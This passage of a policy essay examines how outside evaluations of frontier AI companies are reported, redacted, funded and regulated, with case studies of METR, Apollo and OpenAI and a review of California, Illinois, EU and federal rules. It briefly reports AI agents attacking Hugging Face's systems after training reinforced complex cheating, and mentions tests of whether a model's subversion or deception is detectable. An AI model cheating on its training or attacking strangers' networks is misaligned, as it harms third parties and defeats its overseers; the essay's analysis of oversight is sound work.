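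Who sees the findings matters as much as what they measure. Diners can avoid a restaurant with a bad grade, but most households cannot switch water suppliers, so the Massachusetts results suggest that customers can influence a company even when they cannot leave it. They do need to care about the fault, and diners and water customers had reason to because they were the people who would fall ill. When an AI agent attacks a stranger's computers, the victim may never have bought anything from the developer, and the customer may be happy with the agent. Hugging Face's choice of supplier, for example, was not the reason it was harmed. If a new model is 10% better at programming and twice as likely to break into someone else's network, many customers will still prefer it. Investors, insurers, staff and governments have more reason to care about harm to strangers, because lawsuits and new rules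 can cost a developer money.

The companies in the successful cases also knew how to fix the fault. A restaurant can clean its kitchen, and Microsoft could train its program on a wider range of faces. AI companies can fix some faults as easily. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent after a private report from CAISI, so publicity was hardly necessary. Publicity should make the most difference to faults that a company can fix but would rather not spend money or time on, such as thin monitoring or rushed testing. When nobody knows how to solve a problem, publicity can do little except perhaps persuade a company to wait.

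Gray Swan's first results could allow a better study than the one on facial analysis, because they provide a baseline for every developer in the tracker. Researchers could repeat the tests after a year, with fresh questions to guard against contamination. To find out whether publicity caused a real improvement, they would also need to measure some faults at the start and keep those results private. If the published faults then shrank faster than the unpublished ones at the same companies, publicity would be the most likely reason. Researchers would have to exclude any fault dangerous enough to need urgent repair, since its developer should hear about it at once.

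## What a public report must contain to be useful

Restaurant grades and water reports are useful because a dirtier kitchen or a more careless supplier would produce a different grade or report. An AI company's evaluator, however, might write only that it had extensive access, that staff cooperated fully, and that the company is committed to improving its safeguards, all of which could be true whether or not the safeguards worked. A report that would read the same whether the results were good or bad is symbolic, because the public learns little from it except that an evaluation took place.

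Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's monitoring is poor. If evaluators write "the company takes monitoring seriously" about every company they visit, that sentence should leave the reader's estimate at 30%. Now suppose evaluators plant fake incidents and can truthfully write "monitoring caught at least 90% of them" for 80% of companies with good monitoring but only 10% of those with poor monitoring. That sentence should lower the reader's estimate to about 5%.

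Anyone can test each part of a report by asking what a reader could not work out without that part.

| Part of the report | What a reader cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Whether any result could have counted against the company |
| Model version and dates | Whether the result applies to the model on sale |
| Access given and refused | Whether the evaluator could look where a problem was likely |
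| Method | Whether the evaluator tried hard enough to find one |
| Result with its uncertainty | How big the problem is, and how much of the figure could be luck |
| Limits | What the evaluator left untested |
| Funding and other ties | Whether the evaluator had a reason to be lenient |
| Redaction statement | Whether the missing passages would change the conclusion |
| Company's response | Whether the company disputes the finding or says it has fixed the fault |

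The claim being assessed is the most important item in a report because the others make little sense without it. Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, and they are specific enough to turn out false. One is that the reasoning behind any subversion by a model would be detectable.

Many claims also need a numerical threshold set before testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a developer decides in advance that a score below 60% on laboratory troubleshooting questions would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, because science undergraduates score 60%. A developer that chose the threshold after testing could set it above its model's score.

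Refused access is the easiest item to leave out of a public report. According to MINT Research, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI that their investigation of the Hugging Face attack would not cover how the agents' behaviour arose during training. OpenAI reported in its own post on the same day that training had reinforced complex cheating. The public therefore had only the company's account of how the problem arose. Readers could work this out because the investigators disclosed their scope.

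Governments have published some advice on method. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It recommends that evaluators who adjust their prompts between runs document each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. But the guidance covers only automatically graded tests, and leaves out tests of safeguards and how to interpret results. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that evaluators should specify which contexts their results apply to.

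### METR's report on Anthropic's research

In November 2026 METR published a report on how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. It contains most of the items in the table, and it shows how much less a reader can learn when one of them is weak.

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR warned that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a narrower calculation from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave both estimates and acknowledged that the index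 might exaggerate progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 system card. METR explained that its own estimate was higher because it had included unreleased models. Staff had also guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR reported this but called it very weak evidence. A company writing its own announcement might have put the 12-fold guess in the headline, or left it out to look cautious.

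Anthropic then used its right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR disclosed this and said the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

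The report is more than symbolic, since METR could have found no acceleration. But outsiders can't check the main finding, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement about it within METR's team. McCaslin and colleagues propose a partial remedy, in which the developer shows the missing details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement about them in its report. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap would not rule this out.

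### One result written three ways

In an invented example, a company claims that its safeguard lets through at most 5% of requests for help with breaking into computer networks. An evaluator draws 200 such requests at random from a large collection and tries each one once. The safeguard lets through 12 of them, or 6%. The 95% interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. A range calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 out of 100 such tests.

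The company might write this in its system card:

> Independent experts tested our safeguards extensively and confirmed that they block the overwhelming majority of harmful requests.

It could have written the same sentence after two failures or after 30. A reader can infer that a test took place and that the safeguard probably works more often than not, but can't use the sentence to compare this model with another.

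A bare summary is better:

> The safeguard failed in 12 of 200 runs (6%).

A reader who knows some statistics can work out the confidence interval from these figures. Other readers may conclude that the company has missed its 5% target, which the evidence does not establish. They also can't tell whether the evaluator tested the model now on sale, how hard the evaluator tried or whether the fault remains.

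A useful summary might read as follows:

> We tested the company's claim that its safeguard fails on no more than 5% of requests for help with breaking into computer networks. We tested the 3 March version from 10 to 21 March. Customers now use a later version. We had a normal customer's access, except that the company agreed not to ban us. We asked for the safeguard's logs, but the company refused. We drew 200 requests at random from 2,000 that two security specialists had written, and tried each once. The safeguard failed 12 times (6%, with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 10.2%). This result neither confirms nor refutes the claim. We did not test long conversations or languages other than English. The company paid us a fixed fee in advance. At its request we removed the wording of the successful requests, which does not affect our conclusions. The company says it has since improved the safeguard,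 but we have not tested the new version.

This takes about 150 words, so lack of space is not a good reason to publish less. A reader can see that the 5% claim is unresolved. If the failure rate stayed at 6%, the evaluator would need more than 2,000 runs to show that it was above 5%, and a customer who cared about the difference could ask for that many runs.

The detail about bans also matters. An attacker who could keep sending new requests, each with a 6% chance of success, would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Across the interval, that chance ranges from 30% to 66%. A company that bans people after two or three suspicious requests is much safer than you would expect from the 6%, and one that never bans anyone is much less safe.

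The report should also include numbers about the repair. A safeguard that was no better than before would still have a 29% chance of passing all 20 further runs, so a company's announcement that the new version had done so would be weak evidence that the repair worked.

### What the proposed standards cover

The STREAM standard of McCaslin and colleagues goes into the most detail about results. Eight people wrote it, including staff of METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, a research group on AI governance, in consultation with 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of what a model knows about chemical and biological weapons, and a report scores one, half or zero points on each. For full marks, a developer must give, among other things, the exact version tested, the safeguards active at the time, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores.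 It must also disclose how much time its staff had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreements about what they mean.

STREAM's summary checklist has no item for who paid the evaluator or what access the company refused, probably because it was written mainly for developers' own reports. STREAM also warns that it measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could score full marks by perfectly describing a useless test, although readers could then see that the test was useless. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from the spring of 2025 with the standard. All three predate STREAM, so they can serve as a baseline for later reports.

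AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum standard that METR, SecureBio and Transluce already use, is strongest on the evaluator's working conditions and independence from the company, where STREAM is weakest. Bak-Coleman (2026), the standard's best-informed critic so far, thinks its conflict-of-interest rules have many loopholes (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*).

The AEF-1 checklist asks whether any of the evaluator's staff "simultaneously work for" the company under evaluation or a direct competitor. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company's research, yet METR could accurately answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic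 invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still held it.

Bak-Coleman's criticism is fair about the checklist but a little too harsh on the standard as a whole, which includes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts. He appears to have learned of the job talks from METR's disclosures, which he links to. Still, people filling in a form tend to answer the questions on it, and it would be easy to add one about recent jobs and pending offers.

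AVERI, the nonprofit that took part in the double-blind test of Gemini, has tried to grade how deeply an auditor looks. In January 2026 its head, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, published *Frontier AI Auditing* with 47 co-authors. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. According to the security blog RockCyber, it recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and describes the top two as not yet feasible. It also proposes eight general principles, including independence, clarity and access to information, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*.

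Readers could quickly learn from a published level how much the auditor could see. But a company could truthfully advertise that it had been "audited to level 2" even if the audit went badly, so the level is useful only alongside the result.

According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, OpenAI's September principles say that the evaluator and the company should agree on clearly defined questions, and that the evaluator should be competent and independent and use transparent methods. Access should be proportionate and respect legal, security and intellectual-property limits, and publication should protect confidential information. A report that follows these principles could be excellent or almost empty, because the company has a say in the questions and the access. To cover every item in the table, an evaluator could use STREAM's criteria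 for the results and AEF-1 for the working conditions, then add any refusals of access and the company's response.

### What happened to METR's advice on gpt-oss

When an evaluator reviews a company's methods, its main findings may be recommendations, and readers then need to know what the company did about them. One example is METR's review of the tests behind gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download in 2025.

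Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to see how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology and hacking. OpenAI said that few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this work, so it asked outside reviewers to criticise its methods instead. One reviewer, METR, made 17 recommendations, six of which it marked as highly urgent, and later published their outcomes.

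| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to perform at its best | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Reducing the risk | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted. METR's figures add up to eight, with one more urgent item partly addressed, which may explain the difference. The total is less informative than the details, because a company could adopt 16 trivial suggestions, reject the one that mattered and report a 94% adoption rate. METR's urgency ratings make this harder to hide, provided the evaluator sets them before it knows the company's answer.

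METR had paid special attention to ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten experts on the other three biology tests but not on this one. OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so it fixed the test and reran it on all its models. It also trained gpt-oss on similar material, as METR had suggested, so that a low score would be better evidence of low ability.

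OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent item, a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as highly capable, and therefore more dangerous. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. The public can read the test scores but doesn't know what score would have led OpenAI to classify the model as highly capable.

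METR also disclosed one cut. OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential, had asked METR to remove a comparison between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. The comparison was part of METR's discussion of those criteria, so the cut affected the most contested item.

From the start, a recommendation counted only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days, and METR was not asked to judge whether OpenAI should release the model. A high adoption rate under these rules would show that OpenAI was willing to make quick improvements, but not that the release was safe.

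### Registering evaluations in advance

A report can contain every item in the table and still mislead if it is the most favorable of several. If the company in the invented example commissioned five separate tests of 200 runs each and published only the one with the fewest failures, it would on average report about eight failures, or 4%, although the true rate was 6%. A paper on AI leaderboards, which MINT Research checked, found that Meta had tested 27 private model variants before releasing Llama 4. Those tests concerned general performance, but a developer could do the same with safety tests.

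A public register would prevent this kind of selection. Before starting work, the evaluator would enter its name, the company's name, the claim it planned to test, the model version and the expected report date. Readers could then see when a report was missing. Under the disclosure model discussed earlier, they need to see this to draw conclusions from silence. *PREP-Eval v1.0* offers evaluators a protocol for registering their plans and for documenting and justifying any departures.

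A company could get around a register by running the test privately first and registering only a repeat it expected to pass. The evaluator could reduce this risk by using questions the company had never seen. A company could also insist on a claim so vague that any result would fit it. California will soon have a register of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), but a list of evaluators would not reveal that one of their reports was missing.

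Some plans are too sensitive to publish in advance, and OpenAI may believe this about its biology thresholds. It could still publish a hash of the document that contains them. If it later showed the document to a government or an evaluator, they could use the hash to check that the document had not changed. OpenAI would have to be limited to one such document for each model, because otherwise it could write several and reveal the most convenient one.

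### Protecting the text from cuts and delays

A contractual right to publish stops a company from blocking a report altogether, but the company can still cut what makes the report convincing. METR's report on Anthropic shows how far redaction can go even when the company does not try to block publication. A stronger clause would list what the company may never remove: the claim, the model version and dates, the access the company refused, the main result with its uncertainty, the evaluation's limits and its funding. These would not normally help an attacker or show competitors how the model works. If a result would, the evaluator could publish it in broader terms.

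The company could still protect itself by narrowing the claim before signing, or keeping the evaluator away from the records most likely to produce a bad finding. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams. An evaluator should therefore publish both the questions, access and team members it proposed and the ones it ended up with.

A fixed review period helps prevent a company from delaying a report until it is no longer useful. If the company had 30 days to object and stayed silent, the evaluator could publish on day 31. But the company might still delay the report by objecting to 200 passages on the last afternoon, or by handing over its data so late that the evaluator had nothing to send for review. The contract could require the company to give a reason for each objection and let the evaluator publish the undisputed text on time, marking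 where passages were left out. The period should be longer only for weaknesses that attackers could exploit before the company repaired them.

Currently, the company usually decides what counts as its own trade secret when it and the evaluator disagree about a redaction. A neutral judge with technical knowledge and no financial ties to either side could instead read the disputed passage and rule on it. In a case like Anthropic's, the judge might agree that publishing the exact causes of faster progress would help competitors, but still ask the company to publish rough ranges.

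A company could defeat this arrangement by choosing a friendly judge, or by disputing so many passages that a small nonprofit could not afford to argue. The two sides should agree on the judge before the evaluation starts, when neither knows the results. The company should also pay for any dispute it loses.

### When an evaluation stops early

A company that expects a bad result may prefer to end the evaluation. If the contract then bars the evaluator from disclosing this, outsiders will assume that the work is still going on or was never very important. American law deals with a similar problem in financial auditing. When a listed company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements, and the former auditor states whether it agrees with that account. An AI evaluator's contract could require a similar short public notice.

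The company could get round the rule by delaying the evaluation instead of ending it early. For example, it could take three weeks to answer each request until the agreed time ran out, and then decline to renew the contract. This is a real possibility when Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. It would be safer to require a notice at the end of every evaluation, listing the questions in the original plan and which of them the evaluator could answer.

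An evaluator may hesitate to publish such a notice if the company could sue over it. In its letter, AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

### Who pays the evaluator

OpenAI's promise about payment does not cover rehiring an evaluator after a bad result. An evaluator that earned half its income from one company would know that a critical report could lose it that customer. Independent funding is meant to keep evaluators from softening their reports for this reason.

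METR relies on donations. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts computing credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Bak-Coleman objects that donations can also create conflicts of interest, because AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. Donations are unlikely to pay for regular evaluations of every large developer.

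Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. A single company could then no longer punish an evaluator by hiring a different one. But the Forum's members are the companies the fund's evaluators would examine, and they could agree to pay in less after a year of unfavorable findings. Fixing contributions several years ahead and keeping company staff off the board would make that harder.

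Brundage suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. Companies would keep paying for evaluations, but someone else would choose the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to handle accreditation and funding, and that body could also choose the evaluators.

Only the developer can give an evaluator access to an unreleased model, so no fund can buy that access. A company that disliked a report could still pay its full share and give the same evaluator less access next time. It could also offer the evaluator's best researcher a job. Longer contracts, covering several models instead of one, would weaken the threat of lost access. If evaluators also published yearly figures on their access requests, readers could check whether each company reduced access mainly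 after critical reports.

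## Whether publication has to be required by law

A company can refuse a contract that gives an evaluator strong publication rights, or sign one and decline to renew it after a bad report. Some people therefore want the law to require publication. Their opponents think legislators would be writing rules while evaluators are still learning how to do their tests.

Some frontier developers now want legal requirements. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Amodei had already asked for binding regulation in a June essay, quoted at length in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 813* (2026). He compared frontier models to aircraft, and wanted qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models and the government to block the release of any that failed. President Trump prefers self-regulation,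 and presented the White House Accord as an agreement to "self-police", according to the Associated Press.

### Leaving a scheme when the results are bad

Suppose ten companies join a voluntary scheme that publishes a report on each of them every year. Each company has a one in five chance of a bad report in any year, and leaves the scheme before its first bad report is published. After five years, only about three companies remain, and every report the scheme has published is good. If the law required publication, a company could avoid it only by giving up its business where the law applies. A legal duty also protects the more open companies, because a developer that publishes its faults no longer looks worse than a competitor that doesn't.

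Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes a related case for requiring outside verification as well as disclosure. It quotes the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which concluded that "Transparency alone is insufficient" after pointing out that tobacco companies had distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

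The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups made the opposing argument in a letter against an early version of one of California's auditing bills. They called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources for complex audits. If a law required audits, today's improvised methods could become the legal standard, and companies would work to satisfy a checklist. These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but Anthropic took a similar view in 2024. It expected the law to require outside testing eventually, but thought that nobody yet knew the right standards and that building prototypes was the way to find them.

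This objection is much stronger against some legal duties than others. A duty to be audited requires someone to decide what counts as a competent audit. A duty to report to the government is useful only if an official can understand the report and act on it. A duty to publish could leave the choice of methods to the evaluator and only require the company to release the evaluator's conclusions, the limits of the work and any access the company refused. Readers could then criticise a weak method, and evaluators could replace it without waiting for a new law. But a duty to publish on its own would give companies a reason to avoid evaluation, so it works best alongside a duty to be evaluated.

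### California regulates disclosure and auditors separately

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

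As ZwillGen points out, a system card can satisfy these requirements, so the law mostly made existing practice compulsory. The law does reduce one of the uncertainties in Dye's model of silence, since a large developer can no longer leave readers unsure whether outsiders helped assess a new model. But the company still writes the summary, and it could meet the requirement with a sentence or two about the evaluator's role while leaving out any disagreement with the evaluator.

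California nearly went further by requiring annual outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. In the July 2025 version of the bill, the audits would have begun in 2030. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* explained that the delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The results would have gone to the attorney general, but legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

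In September 2026 California enacted two laws about auditors. Under the first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". Each recognised organisation must report every year on its methods, funding and governance, but need not report what it found at any company. The law expressly does not require developers to hire one.

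Early drafts of SB 813 would have rewarded developers for voluntarily having their models certified. A developer could have used the certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury, and a later draft would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. This might have attracted companies that would otherwise avoid evaluation, but it would also have encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final version, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome.

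The second law, CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates the public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. The auditor's report must give the results, the basis for them, and any important gaps in the auditor's access. However, the auditor has to give the report only to the company, and the law does not require either to publish it.

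AB 1405 also forbids people from discussing a job with the company while they are working on such an audit. METR disclosed a conflict of this kind in its work on Anthropic, though that work probably falls outside the law's definition of an audit. An earlier draft of the law would have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor who hopes for a job can wait until the audit ends to ask.

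### Illinois requires an audit and its publication

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It and Illinois's SB 315 use much the same template as SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois added an annual audit requirement, which Wilson Sonsini describes as the first for large frontier developers in the United States.

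The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

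The auditor must describe its methods, the information it reviewed and its staff's conflicts of interest, so readers will learn more about the work than they do from most system cards. However, the audit mainly checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the report must also explain each deviation and recommend improvements. An auditor could meet all these requirements without testing a model.

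A company can make such an audit easier to pass by promising less. If its framework guarantees outside evaluators 20 business days with each model and the company allows only 15, the auditor should report a deviation. If the framework offers outside testing "as appropriate", the company might comply by allowing five. An audit could become compliance paperwork in this way even with an excellent auditor. Publication offers some protection, because readers can compare frameworks and see which company promises least.

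Illinois also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for frontier AI. It has set a date for the audits and expects the standards to be ready by then, whereas California is developing criteria for auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. The Illinois approach risks some poor early audits, but it gives evaluators and companies a reason to agree on standards by a fixed date.

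The company redacts the report before publishing it. According to DLA Piper (2026), the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the redacted version too. An official who saw only that version could tell no better than the public whether an important finding was missing. But according to the legislative analysis of SB 813, the Illinois bill gives these officials access to audit reports, so they may be able to ask for more than the redacted version.

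### The European code sends more to regulators than to the public

The EU's AI Act has imposed safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

Under the Code, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks and safeguards. Independent outside evaluators must also evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The developer's report must include any available reports by the outside evaluators.

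The public gets much less. A signatory publishes a summary of its model report only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The summary must describe in general terms the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but it need not include the evaluator's own report. The signatory may also remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

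The Code lets evaluators control the publication of their own findings, subject to any confidentiality obligations they have already accepted. An evaluator whose contract gives the company a right to approve publication could therefore send its report to Brussels through the company and still need permission to publish it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create national rules. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As of 17 September, its main sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. He thought the bill could join other AI bills in a package eligible for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

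The bill would require large developers to have an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have a federally licensed evaluator judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were good enough, including for models they use only internally. This would avoid much of the problem with modest promises, because a company could follow its own framework perfectly and still get a bad report.

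The evaluator would send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not edit the government's copy. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version, describing each cut and giving a reason for it. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad. The department would have 30 days to rule on a challenge and could read the original text. This would provide something like the neutral judge that voluntary contracts lack, but outside readers and the evaluator could not bring a challenge.

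A company could also redact a lot for one of the permitted reasons, protecting its "risk-prevention mechanisms", because the evaluator's main job would be to assess those mechanisms. In the six-monthly reports, the company could redact for this reason only as far as was reasonably necessary, so much would depend on how strictly officials interpreted that limit.

The bill also would not require the company to publish two of the evaluator's documents. If new information convinced an evaluator that its earlier verdict was no longer valid, it would have to tell the company and the government within seven days. But the duty to publish covers only the regular reports, so readers might go on trusting a favourable verdict that the evaluator had withdrawn, perhaps for about seven months until the next report. The company would also have to show the evaluator what it was doing about each criticism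 and send the evaluator's opinion of those repairs to the government, but it would not have to publish that opinion. Requiring the company to publish both documents would make the bill considerably more useful to the public, and the company could still redact them.

The bill would replace most state rules on the subject. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Large developers would have up to a year after enactment to hire a compliance auditor. If the bill became law at the end of 2027 and overrode state laws immediately, the first federal audits might begin almost a year after the Illinois audits would have.

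The table separates the three kinds of duty. The last two columns show who publishes and who may remove material.

| Law or bill | Main dates | Duty to be audited | Duty to report to government | Duty to publish about outside evaluation | Right to redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | None | Safety incidents and summaries of some risk assessments | Large developers summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part | The developer, which must describe and justify the cuts |
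| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | None | Safety incidents | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| California SB 813 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | None | Evaluators report on their methods and independence | None for findings about companies | The evaluator, which must describe and justify the cuts |
| California AB 1405 | Registration from 1 January 2029 | None | Auditors register with the state | The state publishes auditors' details but not their reports | The auditor may cut trade secrets from its description of its procedures |
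| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Annual, for large developers | Audit report and safety incidents | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Outside evaluation for signatories, with exceptions | Model report, with any available evaluators' reports | The developer summarises its model report where managing the risks requires it | The developer |
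| FRONTIER Act | Still a bill in September 2026 | Annual for large developers, and at least six-monthly assessment for the largest | Audits, assessments and safety incidents | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The developer, though officials can challenge cuts to the six-monthly reports |

### Penalties for false or missing information

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each such violation or for failing to publish a required document. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, too, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, so a customer or evaluator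 who spots a false statement has to persuade the attorney general to act.

A fine of $1 million may be too small to change a company's decision. Suppose publishing a bad audit would cost a company $8 million in lost business. If a court counted the missing report as one violation, the company would save $7 million by hiding it, at least until someone found out. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued, so the maximum fine would exceed $8 million on the ninth day. In Europe, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties or giving regulators misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

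These rules could apply to statements that are accurate but misleading, such as the 87.5% figure in the invented system card. SB 53 covers misleading statements as well as false ones, and the federal bill would forbid a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in a transparency report. A prosecutor could enforce either rule much more easily with the evaluator's full results.

California's rule also applies to statements a company makes voluntarily, so a lawyer might advise a developer to publish only the legal minimum. The good-faith exception should reassure a company that reports its evaluator's doubts along with the conclusion, but it gives much less protection to a company that edits the doubts out.

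Penalties for evaluators are lighter. An auditor that breaks AB 1405 can lose its registration, and the state may refer the case for further action. The FRONTIER Act would forbid licensed evaluators from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting important facts. But its fines for violating the assessment rules apply to developers, so an evaluator would mainly risk its licence. Licensed evaluators would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. That might encourage more organisations to do the work, but it would also weaken one reason to do it carefully. The immunity would not protect an evaluator from a company that sued it for publishing too much.

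### A legal minimum and what companies publish beyond it

The best voluntary agreements already give evaluators a larger role in publication than any of these American laws do. Apollo can publish its own report on OpenAI and explain how redactions affected its conclusions. Under SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, the company publishes the auditor's report, and under the FRONTIER Act, which is federal, the company also explains its own redactions. But the FRONTIER Act would be better for readers than the terms of OpenAI's monitoring pilot, which kept the redactions secret.

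Anthropic has proposed a law closer to Apollo's terms. Under the framework it released with Amodei's June essay, the evaluator would publish its own review of the company's risk report, covering whether the redactions were appropriate and important and whether the evaluator disagreed with any of the company's main claims. The evaluator could generally publish anything that wasn't confidential, including complaints about how the company behaved during the review. Anthropic could still have cut METR's evidence on research speed under this rule, but every evaluator would have the right to disclose such a cut.

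Companies sometimes publish more than they have to. For example, no American state law in force in November 2026 required OpenAI to let Apollo or Transluce publish a report. OpenAI and Anthropic also publicly supported the Illinois bill, which suggests they did not regard a redacted annual audit as a serious threat. Their support is weaker evidence that they would accept a law giving evaluators control of the text.

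A legal minimum could also reduce voluntary evaluation. Once a company has a signed compliance audit on its website, it may see less reason to invite a more searching evaluator. The few dozen capable organisations might also spend their time on compulsory audits, which offer steadier income than research on whether a model deceives its developer. Legislators could limit this by letting an evaluation count towards the legal duty if the evaluator investigated harder questions and published the answers. SB 813 takes a modest step in this direction by requiring the state to accept, where practicable, existing audits that meet similar requirements.
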